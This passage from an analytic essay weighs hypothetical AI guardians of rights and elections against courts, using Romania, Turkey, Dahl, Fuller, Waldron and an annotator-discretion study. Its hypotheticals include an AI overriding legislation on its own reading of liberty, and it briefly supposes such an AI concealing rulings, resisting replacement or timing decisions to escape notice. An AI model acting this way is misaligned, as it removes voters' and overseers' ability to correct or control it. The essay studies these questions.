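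Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) describes how quickly the Court changed its mind. It ordered a recount, found no fraud and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified intelligence reports alleging manipulation of TikTok, suspicious payments and interference by a foreign state. On 5 December the Court said it would consider new complaints only after the run-off. The next day it annulled the whole election. By then more than 50,000 Romanians abroad had voted in the run-off, according to Libertatea's *Șefa CCR explică de ce au fost anulate alegerile din 2024*.

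The judges were unanimous. They relied on an article of the constitution that tells the Court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, and passed over the provision of the election law on fraud that they had applied four days earlier. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarises their reasons:

- One candidate had benefited from covert online promotion, partly by means of AI, without the labels that electoral law requires.
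- Social media platforms had given him preferential treatment.
- He had declared a campaign budget of zero, which the intelligence reports contradicted.
- Voters had therefore received distorted information and could not express their will freely.

None of this concerns Georgescu's policies, so on paper the judges were acting as Ely's referees. That is harder to accept because in October they had removed another nationalist, Diana Șoșoacă, from the ballot, partly because she had spoken against membership of NATO and the European Union. A dissenting judge objected that no law let the Court exclude candidates for their opinions.

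The annulment divided politicians, though not simply by who gained from it. The Social Democratic prime minister supported the Court, while Georgescu and two far-right parties called the decision a judicial coup, according to PISM (2024), a Polish foreign policy institute. Lasconi, who opposed Georgescu but lost her place in the run-off, called it "illegal and illegitimate". In November 2026, Digi24's *Elena Lasconi, la doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (2026) quoted her still calling it the most wretched violation of democracy in Romania.

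Critics also doubted the evidence. Gabriel Elefteriu, of the think tank Council on Geostrategy, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference". The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, according to an investigative news outlet, a centrist party, possibly hoping to take votes from another far-right candidate, had originally paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. If so, the campaign was still covert, but the claim of a foreign attack is much weaker.

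The most useful standards for such cases come from the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, thinks judges should annul a vote only when irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It considers requiring proof that the result would have changed too strict. Judges must hear the people affected and may not rely solely on classified intelligence. If they act without a complaint, they must show why the irregularities may have mattered. The Commission adds that success on social media does not show that a candidate broke any rule.

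The Commission declined to examine the Romanian ruling itself, but both sides have claimed its support. The Court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the Commission had backed the Court's reasons, according to Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections*. The rights group APADOR-CH, in *Venice Commission*, concluded from the same report that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The group has the better case on procedure, because the Court acted on its own initiative and nobody could appeal.

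The ruling also kept the outgoing president, Klaus Iohannis, in office after his term ended on 21 December. The Court was guarding an election, but it had postponed one and extended an incumbent's time in power, which is uncomfortably close to what the 290 legislators do. Iohannis resigned in February 2025 under threat of impeachment. In March the electoral bureau rejected Georgescu's new candidacy, and the Court upheld the decision. George Simion, another far-right leader, won the first round of the rerun on 4 May with about 41%, but Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May by about 54% to 46%. The Court refused Simion's request to annul that result.

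So Romanians did get a president chosen by most voters, less than six months after the annulment. But the rerun can't show whether the annulment was justified, because the winner of the annulled first round was not on the ballot. In August 2026 Romania's High Court cleared the way for him and 21 others to face charges of acting against the constitutional order, as Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*. The case concerns alleged plans for unrest after the annulment, so convictions would not prove that the first round was unsound.

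### Turkey's guardians

Romania's Court stepped in once, whereas Turkey's army and Constitutional Court did so repeatedly over five decades. The army cited a law that made it responsible for protecting the republic. The constitution that followed the first coup created Turkey's Constitutional Court, which could ban political parties.

| Date | What the guardian did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
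| May 1960 | The army overthrew Adnan Menderes's government | The military regime hanged Menderes in 1961; a successor to his party won the 1965 election |
| March 1971 | Generals forced the prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, to resign | Demirel returned to office in 1975 |
| September 1980 | The army dissolved parliament and later all parties | A new constitution in 1982; the generals' preferred party came last of three in the 1983 election |
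| February to June 1997 | Generals pressed the Islamist prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, to leave office | He resigned in June |
| January 1998 | The Court banned Erbakan's Welfare Party, the largest in parliament | Its politicians regrouped in the Virtue Party |
| June 2001 | The Court banned the Virtue Party | Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and others founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won the 2002 election |
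| May 2007 | The Court annulled parliament's first vote on the AKP's candidate for president | The AKP won an early election with about 47%; its candidate became president in August |
| July 2008 | Six of the Court's eleven judges voted to ban the AKP, one fewer than a ban required | The party lost half its state funding for the year and stayed in power |

When the guardians removed a party, its supporters usually found another to vote for. Erdoğan's government eventually changed the guardians. A 2010 referendum enlarged the Court and changed how its judges were chosen. After part of the army failed in another coup attempt in July 2016, the government dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors. The V-Dem Institute began classifying Turkey as an autocracy during the 2010s.

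Admirers of the old guardians can say that these events justify their fears about Erdoğan, while critics can reply that decades of bans and coups taught his supporters to see independent institutions as enemies, which made those institutions easier to take over. We can't test which side is right, but intervention failed to secure what the guardians wanted, even though they could use military force.

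Ely would reject most of this, since Turkey's guardians were protecting secularism, which is a substantive value. But they also claimed to be defending democracy, and sometimes outsiders agreed. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the ban on the Welfare Party, partly because some of its leaders wanted separate legal systems for different religions and had not ruled out force. But the court ruled against Turkey when it used the same power to ban several left-wing and Kurdish parties.

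Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled the 2007 presidential vote on procedural grounds that required no theory of secularism. The constitution required the votes of two thirds of parliament, 367 of 550 members, to elect a president in the first round. The judges decided that 367 members also had to be present for the vote to count, so the opposition could block it by staying away. For a few months, the ruling kept a party with a clear majority from choosing the president.

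### What an electoral AI would still have to judge

An AI told only to protect elections would face the same questions. In Romania, it would have had to decide when promotion becomes manipulation. It might find networks of fake accounts faster than any judge, and that evidence would be valuable, but it would still have to decide whether the videos changed the result and whether concealed funding matters more than nine million votes. Scott Alexander's AI soldiers, loyal to democracy itself, would have faced a starker choice that December between obeying the Court and protecting the run-off.

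Designers could limit the AI to rules that require little judgment. Austria's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential run-off in 2016 because officials had passed results to journalists early and mishandled postal votes, though it found no intentional fraud. An AI could reliably check whether officials follow rules of that sort. It could also keep the electoral register, hold to the election date and count the ballots, without any power to exclude candidates or annul a result. It would then do nothing about a covert campaign like the one alleged in Romania, but that limit seems acceptable because annulling a result takes the choice away from voters.

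Emergencies would still be a problem. Norway's constitution lets two thirds of parliament order a new election if something extraordinary has stopped many people from voting. A country could similarly tell its AI to accept a postponed election only if two thirds of legislators approve. The 290 would fall short, while a wartime coalition like Britain's would pass easily. The AI would then count votes and leave politicians to decide what counts as an emergency. But a dominant party and its allies can sometimes reach two thirds, as Hungary's Fidesz and its allies did in 2010, and an AI following the rule would let them postpone an election.

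Katyal uses Ely for the opposite purpose, to justify having judges review AI. Besides the risk of bias, she stresses that the people affected often cannot find out why a system decided against them. In West Virginia, a private company's algorithm helped cut a severely disabled woman's medical funding from $130,000 to $72,000. A federal court sided with her because the company had not disclosed the factors in its algorithm or a reason specific to her case.

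Katyal lists voter registration among the public tasks that already involve algorithms. The AI in the election case runs the register, and it could wrongly drop a few thousand people from one poor district, who might learn of it only at the polling station. The AI meant to protect their right to vote would then be keeping them from voting, and Ely's theory would give them an unusually strong claim to a judge's help.

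## Does an AI share the limits that make unelected courts tolerable?

Many people who accept judicial review would not give the same power to a stronger institution. They tolerate unelected judges partly because courts cannot enforce their own rulings, must wait for someone to sue, and gradually change as politicians replace departing judges. Bickel's title, *The Least Dangerous Branch*, alludes to an early version of this argument in *Federalist No. 78* (1788), where Alexander Hamilton wrote that the executive "holds the sword of the community" and the legislature controls its money, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment".

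The custody AI in the detention case lacks most of these limits.

| Limit | A supreme court | The custody AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Relies on officials to carry out its rulings | Controls the locks |
| Starting a case | Waits for someone to sue | Checks every arrest as it happens |
| Reach | Decides one case, which other courts then follow | Applies its view to every suspect the same night |
| Turnover | Judges retire or die one at a time | Stays until someone replaces it, perhaps all at once |
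| Silence | May refuse to hear a case | Must leave each door either locked or open |
| Retaliation | Politicians can defy it, add judges or take cases away from it | Depends on who holds the controls |

Designers could build some of these limits into the AI, but most of them would cost the suspects something.

### Carrying out a ruling

Hamilton wrote that judges "can take no active resolution whatever" and depend on the executive even to enforce their judgments. Friedman, in *The Will of the People* (2009), a history of the US Supreme Court and public opinion, quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's remark that the justices have no "standing armies to enforce opinions" and must rely on public confidence. He thinks this weakness has affected the rulings themselves, as when the justices softened their remedy for school segregation because they feared defiance.

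The custody AI can open a cell whether or not anyone has confidence in it. An AI that ran government payments would also have the power of the purse, and could stop the salaries of officers whose arrests it thought unlawful.

Designers could have the AI send a release order and a duty officer unlock the cell. If a fault made the AI order the release of forty people arrested with explosives, the officer could refuse. But an officer who supported the detention law could also refuse, and leave a man in his cell for the month. The check might also weaken over time, because officers who had approved a thousand sensible orders would probably stop reading them.

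### Waiting for a case

Bickel observed in *Foreword* (Harvard Law Review, 1961) that the number of important issues before the Supreme Court in any year depends partly on the "accidents of litigation". Courts can also take years to rule on a law. To examine how often the Court really defeats a majority, the political scientist Robert Dahl counted 78 cases in which it had struck down federal legislation (*Decision-Making in a Democracy*, 1957). In about half of them, the ruling came more than four years after the law had passed.

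Four years is long enough to find out what a law does. The custody AI would release the first suspect on the fifth day, so nobody would learn whether the police solve more plots when they can hold suspects for 30 days. The law's supporters would lose what they had won by vote, and any evidence of whether they were right. The AI's mistakes would also spread faster than a judge's. If a trial judge misreads the right to liberty, one suspect goes free, the government appeals, and other judges may disagree before the error becomes widespread.

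The AI could rule only when a suspect asks, and apply the ruling only to him until a court confirms it. This would fail suspects who did not know they could ask, although a button in every cell would mostly solve that. But every suspect would then press the button, and the AI could answer them all within a minute. Courts hear few cases largely because suing is slow and expensive, and an AI removes the expense. Designers would have to impose an artificial limit, such as ten test cases followed by a three-month pause. The eleventh suspect could fairly complain that his case was no different from the tenth.

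Waiting for someone to bring a case has drawbacks in courts too. A contributor to SCOTUSblog recalls a federal spending programme that raised fundamental questions about the government's powers but that nobody was in a position to challenge. An AI that checked every programme unasked would review programmes like that one.

### How long judges hold out

Dahl concluded that the Court rarely defeats a lasting national majority for long. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint about two in a four-year term, and presidents seldom choose people who oppose their policies. The justices' views were therefore "never for long out of line" with those of the lawmaking majority, by which Dahl meant the president and the majorities in both houses of Congress.

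He tested this on the 38 cases in which the Court had struck down a law within four years of its passage, when the majority behind it was probably still in place. Of these, 23 concerned major policies. Congress and the president eventually reversed the policy result of the Court's decision in 17 of the 23. In the other six, the outcome was unclear or the government had lost interest in the policy.

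"Eventually" could mean a long time. Congress outlawed child labour in 1916, and the Court struck the law down in 1918 by five votes to four. In 1922 the Court blocked a second law, which taxed employers of children. A constitutional amendment then stalled in the states. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941, 25 years after the first law.

Dahl's evidence covers only federal laws, and he used votes in Congress as a proxy for national opinion because there were no polls for most of the period. *The U.S. Supreme Court Is Not a Dahlian Court* (2022) calls his view of the Court "no longer defensible". His mechanism also depends on luck. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in four years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first term. Friedman puts the average gap between retirements at about two and a half years, and says justices are staying longer because they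 join younger and live longer.

Friedman agrees that the Court does not stray far from the public but gives a different reason. Most justices' views drift by their tenth year, so appointments alone cannot keep the Court close to public opinion. He thinks justices watch for trouble and avoid it, and he compares the Court to someone tied to public opinion by a bungee cord. When the Court rules, the public reacts, sometimes for decades, and the justices adjust their later rulings. He admits exceptions, such as the school prayer rulings, which the justices defended despite years of public opposition. *But How Will the People Know?*, a review of his book, goes further and describes public opinion as a "meager influence" on the present Court.

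Recent measurements suggest that public opinion constrains the Supreme Court loosely rather than tightly. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2026), in *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans each April from 2020 to 2025 on the main cases awaiting a decision, and placed the public and the Court on one ideological scale. The Court was to the right of the average citizen in all six years, though the gap was statistically significant in only three. The gap widened in 2021, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and stayed wide in 2022, when the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. It narrowed in 2023, widened in 2024 and narrowed again in 2025.

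The same justice was in the ideological middle of the Court from 2021 to 2025, so new appointments cannot explain those later movements. Jessee and colleagues suggest that the justices may have moderated after a backlash, or may have chosen cases on which conservative rulings were popular. They cannot tell which, and with six data points, some of the movement may reflect only which disputes came up.

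Polls on the Supreme Court term that ended in summer 2026 conflict. The July Marquette Law School Poll (2026) found majorities in favour of 11 of 13 rulings. FiftyPlusOne's *Major Supreme Court decisions this term are underwater with Americans* (2026) reports a survey in which majorities agreed with the Court in only 6 of 14 cases. That survey took place in the spring, before most of the rulings, and used a different list of cases and different wording. People may also have moved towards the Court's position after it ruled, which would make the Court look more representative than it was.

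### A guardian that never retires

A custody AI has no retirement age. If its operators froze the model, it would keep applying the interpretation of liberty it had when training ended, whereas a judge's views can change over time. In practice, suppliers replace models every few months, which creates the opposite problem, because one decision by a ministry or a company could have the effect of replacing every judge overnight.

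A panel of nine models with staggered terms, one expiring every 22 months, would resemble a court more closely. A public body would choose each replacement, and elected members would confirm it. If all nine models opposed the detention law, its supporters would need five replacements, which would take a little over nine years. If only five opposed it, replacing one of them would be enough. Fixed intervals would also remove the luck by which Carter appointed no justices and Trump appointed three.

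The panel would be easier to justify to the dissenting voter in Waldron's argument than a single permanent system, because her representatives would help choose its members. But the nine models might share the same training, so voters could keep winning elections without changing the opinions on the panel.

### Declining to decide

A court that doubts its right to intervene can refuse to hear a challenge, or dismiss it because the wrong person sued or the suit came too early. Bickel called these techniques the passive virtues. He valued them because they let a court leave the argument to politics without upholding the law, which would lend it some approval. A writer in The New York Review of Books thought he was trying to have constitutional law "both ways", with bold principles and prudent restraint. A SCOTUSblog contributor thinks the idea explains little about the Court today, though if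 the justices do choose cases to avoid a backlash, that would be a version of it.

Courts can decline to rule because other people run the jails. The custody AI runs them itself, so at the end of the fourth day it must either release the suspect or keep him. If it makes no decision, it still carries out a default that somebody chose in advance, so it cannot stay neutral.

Designers could make the statute the default and have the AI refer any doubts to a court. The 290 legislators' law would then stay in force until judges ruled, and the judges could still decline to rule. However, the suspect might be held for all 30 days while waiting. Making release the default would spare him that, but the AI's decision would stand for as long as no court ruled.

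A published default is cruder than letting the AI choose when to act, as a prudent judge might, but it is safer. An AI that chose its timing could follow public opinion daily and release unpopular suspects only when voters were paying attention to something else. That would be far more worrying than a judge's occasional tactical delay, because the AI could do it in every case without anyone noticing.

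### Defying, packing and stripping

Judges also know that politicians can retaliate. By Friedman's account, Americans have abolished courts, impeached a justice, defied rulings, added seats to the Supreme Court to change its majority, and taken away its power to hear certain cases. Such retaliation is rarer now, and he thinks this is because the justices have learned not to provoke it.

The threat has not disappeared. In the Marquette Law School Poll of May 2026, the public split evenly on whether to add justices. In its July poll, 54% thought the Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings President Trump might refuse to obey, although that measures suspicion, not what the justices were doing. Many Americans seem to want a court with authority and a way to control it. Verasight's *Where Americans land on the Supreme Court's power* (2026) found that 55% think the Court should decide what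 the Constitution means even against a majority, and 54% want stronger means of controlling it.

The threat of retaliation restrains judges because they want their court to keep its standing. An AI built with the same motive would moderate its rulings to stay in office, but it would also have a reason to conceal its rulings or resist replacement. Its restraint would have to come from a rule instead, such as Thayer's rule that judges should strike down only laws that are clearly unconstitutional. Unlike a court worried about its standing, a rule can't respond to public anger that its designers did not foresee.

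Packing an AI panel might also be too easy. President Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan to add justices to the Supreme Court failed in Congress after months of public argument. A ministry could add ten models to a panel in an afternoon, and the only record might be a line in a software contract. If designers wanted the panel to be as hard to pack as a court, they would need a law requiring a public vote for each change.

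### What weakness costs a minority

Limits that protect majorities from a guardian of rights also reduce what it can do for anyone else. Dahl found that, up to 1957, the Supreme Court had never struck down a federal law for violating the First Amendment's protections for speech and religion. He counted fewer than ten rulings that struck down federal laws to protect other basic liberties. In about fifteen others, the Court had used constitutional rights to defend slaveholders against slaves, white people against Black people, or property owners against workers. He thought it futile to expect much else from judges chosen by the dominant politicians.

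Responsiveness to the public can be just as harmful. When the Court upheld the internment of Japanese Americans, its decision matched public opinion. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 48% said the people interned should not be allowed to return home after the war, and 34% said they should. Friedman calls the main ruling "stark capitulation" to the military and political authorities.

A small religious community that the police singled out under the detention law would be in the same position. The majority against it is likely to last, and a panel with a court's turnover would protect it for perhaps five or ten years. That would spare its members years of repeated detention, and opinion may change in the meantime. Dahl thought the Court did succeed in cases such as *Brown*, where enough national leaders already shared its principles but could not assemble a majority to act on them.

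Weakness matters much less in the election case, because the AI has to hold out only until polling day. A guardian that takes even one year to replace could do that.

### Are these limits simply faults?

Someone impatient with courts might see no virtue in these limits. Gentile's *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (2026) describes courts with growing backlogs, longer proceedings and higher fees, and scholars who believe that algorithms could make justice quicker, cheaper and less corrupt. China's "smart courts", which have handled small civil claims since 2019, have reportedly reduced backlogs. As for appointments, 58% of Americans told the Marquette Law School Poll in July that politics is the justices' main motive. Friedman himself cites studies showing that state high court judges are more likely to uphold death sentences as their own elections approach, and finds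 them "simply nauseating"; an AI faces no election. The New Republic's *Why Law Should Lead* objects to the idea that justices' own views hardly matter beside the public's, and if judges only follow the public, it is hard to see why a country needs them.

Gentile is not persuaded that AI would cure these problems. Standardised decisions may overlook the particulars of a case, and people who distrust the machine may come to distrust the court that uses it. She also notes that Britain has spent heavily on digital courts while cutting legal aid, and that the promised gains in speed have not yet appeared. These objections apply to today's AI courts, and a better system might overcome some of them.

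The case for speed is strongest when the dispute is about one person. Making a suspect wait three weeks to argue that the police arrested the wrong man helps neither him nor democracy, and an AI that heard him within the hour would be applying the legislature's own rules. Striking down the 30-day limit for everyone is different, because legislators and voters need time to respond. A country could use a fast AI for individual cases and slow courts for challenges to the law itself.

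Appointment politics is ugly, but it is the main way voters influence what a court thinks. Germany limits its constitutional judges to single terms of twelve years, which removes much of the luck from appointments while keeping politicians involved. If politicians had no part in choosing an AI, engineers and their employers would make the choice.

The complaint about deference is the most serious, since deference helped put innocent people in camps. But removing it is an improvement only when the court or AI is right. The justices who decided *Dred Scott* believed they were defending a constitutional right to own slaves, and public opinion and a civil war undid their ruling. The child labour rulings lasted until Roosevelt had replaced most of the Court. An AI that read the Constitution as the justices did in 1918, and that issued the factories' permits, could have kept approving the employment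 of ten-year-olds in mills for as long as someone kept it running.

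## Is enforcement by a machine the rule of law?

In 1780 John Adams wrote the hope for "a government of laws and not of men" into the constitution of Massachusetts. The custody AI seems to offer this, since it has no friends in the police and treats the minister's nephew like anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law*, the ideal's basic requirement is that people in authority act within established public norms and not on their own preferences or ideologies. A machine without preferences would seem to meet that requirement automatically.

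*A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) describes fully automated enforcement, in which a red-light camera issues a fine, the money leaves the car owner's bank account, and nobody can appeal. The rule is public, the camera applies it to everyone, and no official's bias affects the result. But if a thief was driving, the owner has no chance to say so. Legal philosophers disagree about how far that chance is part of the rule of law.

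### Rules that people can follow

The formal account concerns the rules themselves. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained it with a parable about a king called Rex. *Thoughtfulness and the Rule of Law*, in the London Review of Books, retells how Rex decides cases on principles nobody can make out, then writes general rules but keeps them secret, and keeps failing until Fuller has identified eight requirements. Laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, possible to obey, fairly stable and made before the conduct they govern, and officials must act as the laws say.

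The economist Friedrich Hayek valued such rules because they make the state predictable, so that people can plan their lives. Fuller thought they also show respect for people, since punishing someone under a secret law treats him as unable to govern his own conduct. Raz's list overlaps with Fuller's but adds independent courts and fair hearings, partly because the law can guide people only if judges apply it correctly.

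The table scores two versions of the custody AI on Fuller's requirements. One limits custody to four days because of how it interprets the right to liberty, and the other applies the new 30-day law.

| Requirement | AI that keeps to four days | AI that applies the 30-day law |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes, the same limit for every suspect | Yes |
| Public | Only if the ministry publishes the AI's interpretation | Yes |
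| Prospective | No, the police learn the limit when the first suspect walks out | Yes |
| Clear | "Liberty" is vague, though four days is not | Yes |
| Consistent | No, the statute allows what the AI prevents | Yes, unless the bill of rights forbids it |
| Possible to obey | Yes, the police can charge or release | Yes |
| Stable | Until someone updates the model | Until the legislature votes again |
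| Applied as announced | Depends on which law counts | Yes, if the statute is valid |

The last requirement matters most, because announced rules are of little use if officials ignore them. If "the law" means the statute, the first AI breaks it each time it releases someone. If it means the bill of rights, that AI may be the only part of the custody system obeying the law, but this depends on what liberty requires, and the legislators disagreed about that. Publishing the four-day limit before the first arrest would end the secrecy and the surprise, but the limit would still conflict with the statute.

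The second AI scores almost perfectly on the formal principles, and would score just as well if the limit were 300 days. Papadaki (2025), in *Can AI Empower the Rule of Law?*, accepts that these principles do not distinguish between the kinds of regime that follow them, and would add equality and democracy to the definition of the rule of law. I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law* warns that automated regulation can weaken the protection people should get from law while keeping "the veneer of legality". A system can therefore score highly on the formal principles and still be seriously unjust.

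The formal account gives the AI more support in the election case, because keeping the original date applies the rule under which citizens voted. The legislators can answer that their postponement is public, is clear, and concerns a future date. Fuller's requirements count against changing the length of a term halfway through, but they do not clearly forbid it.

### A chance to answer

Waldron thinks philosophers who stop at Fuller's list miss much of what people want when they demand the rule of law. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), he points out that people who called for it in Pakistan were objecting to the dismissal of judges, and that lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay were asking for hearings.

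Waldron therefore adds a list of procedures. Before a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss on someone, an impartial tribunal should hear the case, led by a legally trained and independent officer. The person should have a lawyer, time to prepare and some right of appeal. He should be able to attend, question witnesses, offer evidence and argue about what the law means, and the tribunal should give reasons that respond to those arguments. Waldron justifies these procedures by arguing that a person, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has a point of view on what the state is doing to him.

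On this account, the detention law satisfies the rule of law less well than the AI that blocks it. The law imposes a serious loss, a month in a cell, before the suspect has any accusation to answer. The AI prevents that loss without a hearing, but the suspect is unlikely to object.

The missing hearing matters when the AI keeps someone in custody. Suppose the police arrest a man on Monday and on Thursday log a second arrest for a different offence, which restarts the four days. He says both arrests concern the same phone call. The system finds two valid entries in the log and holds him until the next Monday. A tribunal could have asked an officer about the call. Tasioulas (2024) warns in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that litigants may manipulate an AI judge by withholding information or making false claims, and the police could do this easily because they write the log. Fuller's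 last requirement then fails too, since the AI has applied the announced rule to facts that nobody tested.

Predictability is still worth having. Tasioulas cites an American study of randomly assigned asylum applications in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his co-authors use this example to argue for algorithms, which would give the same answer every time. A simple program would do so, but language models often give contradictory answers to close legal questions. Sunstein concedes that a perfectly consistent algorithm may be consistently wrong.

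Waldron admits that his two lists are in tension. If people may argue about what the law means, some of them will persuade the tribunal, and the law becomes harder to predict. He thinks this is largely unavoidable. Designers of a custody AI would face the same problem, because the police can't be sure what the limit is if a good argument can change the AI's decision, and the hearing is only a formality if no argument can.

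### Judgement moved to an earlier stage

An AI can avoid relying on human judgement only if it has a definite rule to apply, such as a 96-hour time limit, and a right to "liberty" does not supply one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who explained that lawmakers cannot settle everything in advance because they don't know what situations will arise and have not fully decided what they want. The paper argues that a language model facing a case the rules don't settle is in much the same position as a judge. A judge looks for patterns in past cases, and a model draws on patterns in its training data. If several patterns fit the new case equally well, the judge chooses by considering justice or policy, and the model's choice depends on the values its developers have tried to train into it.

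Suppose that, in two earlier cases, the country's courts let health officials quarantine travellers for 21 days and struck down a law that let the police lock up vagrants for as long as they saw fit. One reader concludes that liberty forbids the state to confine people on suspicion of wrongdoing without accusing them. She thinks quarantine was acceptable because it treated nobody as a wrongdoer, and she would release the suspect. Another reader concludes that liberty forbids arbitrary confinement. He thinks quarantine was acceptable because it had a fixed limit and a serious danger to justify it, while the vagrancy law had neither. The detention law has both, so he would keep the suspect locked up. Both have read the same clause and the same cases faithfully. An AI could follow either interpretation, depending on choices that people made when they trained it.

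Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how much those choices matter. Developers often train a language model by asking people, called annotators, which of two answers to the same request is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the annotators' choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Buyl and colleagues compare the annotators' freedom to choose to a judge's discretion.

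They examined two public collections of these comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, using 21 principles from Anthropic's work on a collective constitution, including respect for human rights and avoiding cruelty. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, all the principles that applied favoured the same answer, or no principle favoured one answer over the other.

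If the principles agree, an annotator has nothing to decide, so Buyl and colleagues call a contrary choice arbitrary. If they conflict, the researchers count how often each principle wins. Suppose that liberty and public safety favoured different answers in 200 pairs, and annotators chose the liberty answer in 130. Liberty would then beat safety 65% of the time. The researchers turn such results into a priority score *w* for each principle, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. They choose the scores so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the share of conflicts that principle 1 wins against principle 2:

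1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ − w₂))

When two scores differ by about 0.62, the higher-scoring principle wins 65% of the time. The scores rank the principles for each annotator or model. The distance between two rankings is the share of pairs of principles that they put in opposite orders, so it is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones. These are the results on the Anthropic data.

| Who or what chose | Choices against principles that agreed | Distance from human annotators' ranking |
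|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 0% (baseline) |
| Reward model trained on their choices (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Language model trained with a reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35.1% |

The reward model learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language model trained with it did not. The language model's distance from those priorities was 69.0% before that training and 71.2% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Developers who knew exactly how they wanted liberty and safety ranked might therefore still fail to train a model to rank them that way. In a dataset about avoiding harm, the annotators put rejecting cruelty near the top and protecting free speech near the bottom, while the three commercial models mostly put support for democracy, human rights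 and non-Western views first.

"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for what the annotators did, since they were not working from the 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list leaves out. GPT-4o's tiny figure means little because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favoured. The models date from 2024, and the data concern chatbots' answers, not constitutional law. Even so, the study gives good grounds for doubting that a written list of principles determines what a model will do, and Buyl and colleagues conclude that such a list is not enough by itself to steer the model.

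A defender of the custody AI can fairly reply that courts have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists think rule by a politically divided court is as much a rule of men as rule by any other committee. Discretion alone therefore does not disqualify an AI. But a defender who makes this reply can no longer claim that the AI applies the law without anyone's judgement, which was its appeal. Judges also exercise discretion openly and one case at a time, so other judges can correct them, whereas annotators exercise theirs in thousands of small comparisons that hardly anyone reviews.

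### A rule of persons

Pasquale argues that automating a legal decision only moves responsibility from judges and lawyers to the people who write the software. He wants to add "a rule of persons, not machines" to the ideal of the rule of law, so that a particular person is responsible for each legal judgement and explains it in words.

Pasquale thinks most law lies between rigid rules and unlimited discretion, in standards that people can argue about and apply to new facts. When the American social security system introduced a grid of preset factors for deciding disability claims, officials soon regained some discretion because claimants' circumstances varied so much. Pasquale accepts software that issues fishing licences or helps people seal their juvenile criminal records. He also likes analyses that alert judges to their own biases, such as a study that found they granted parole more often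 after a meal break. But he says that even the keenest supporters of legal automation do not want robots to hand down prison sentences.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2019 legal software mostly filled in forms or predicted results. A current language model can apply a loose standard such as "reasonable suspicion" and give reasons in ordinary language. But there is still no person responsible for its decisions, and the ministry, the supplier and the annotators could each blame the others for a wrong release.

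Tasioulas starts from the opposite view, that only results matter. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would let an AI replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions as persuasive as those of human judges. Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the legal profession, thinks it is a mistake to insist that machines reach good decisions the way people do.

In reply, Tasioulas recalls Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two kinds of doctor. Those who treat slaves prescribe without listening or explaining. Those who treat free citizens discuss the illness with the patient and get his consent before treating him. Tasioulas thinks that law should treat people in the second way, because they can weigh reasons and act on them. He argues that a machine judge would fall short in three respects:

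- It may be unable to explain its decision by the legal reasons that led to it.
- It cannot commit itself to a decision and stand behind it, as a judge can, and its designers answer only for the system in general.
- It cannot take part in the reciprocal relationship in which citizens and officials reason about the same public rules, most visibly at a trial.

He does not claim this settles whether to use AI, since better or faster decisions might outweigh the loss. He is also writing about AI judges that decide lawsuits. The suspect whom the custody AI releases has little reason to feel slighted, but the police and the law's supporters have more reason to, because the AI never heard their arguments.

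### Hearings for people who get none

Plato's comparison leaves out the patient who has no doctor. Tasioulas himself reports that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and that courts have backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Without an AI, a man in a cell at three in the morning may wait days for a hearing. An AI could listen to him in his own language, ask about the phone call, and explain why the second arrest restarted the clock. Papadaki similarly thinks language models could inform citizens who have little time or money and help them take part in politics.

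This is a strong reason to let an AI hear people, but a weaker reason to give it the final say. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, observes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most countries' courts already make this distinction. They accept AI as a way to widen access and save time, but hold that it should not replace judges, at least for now. Pasquale adds that the worse people now do a job, the better a robot looks. A government that had badly underfunded its courts could use their delays to justify the AI, and then use the AI to justify not repairing the courts.

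### Reasons that did not cause the decision

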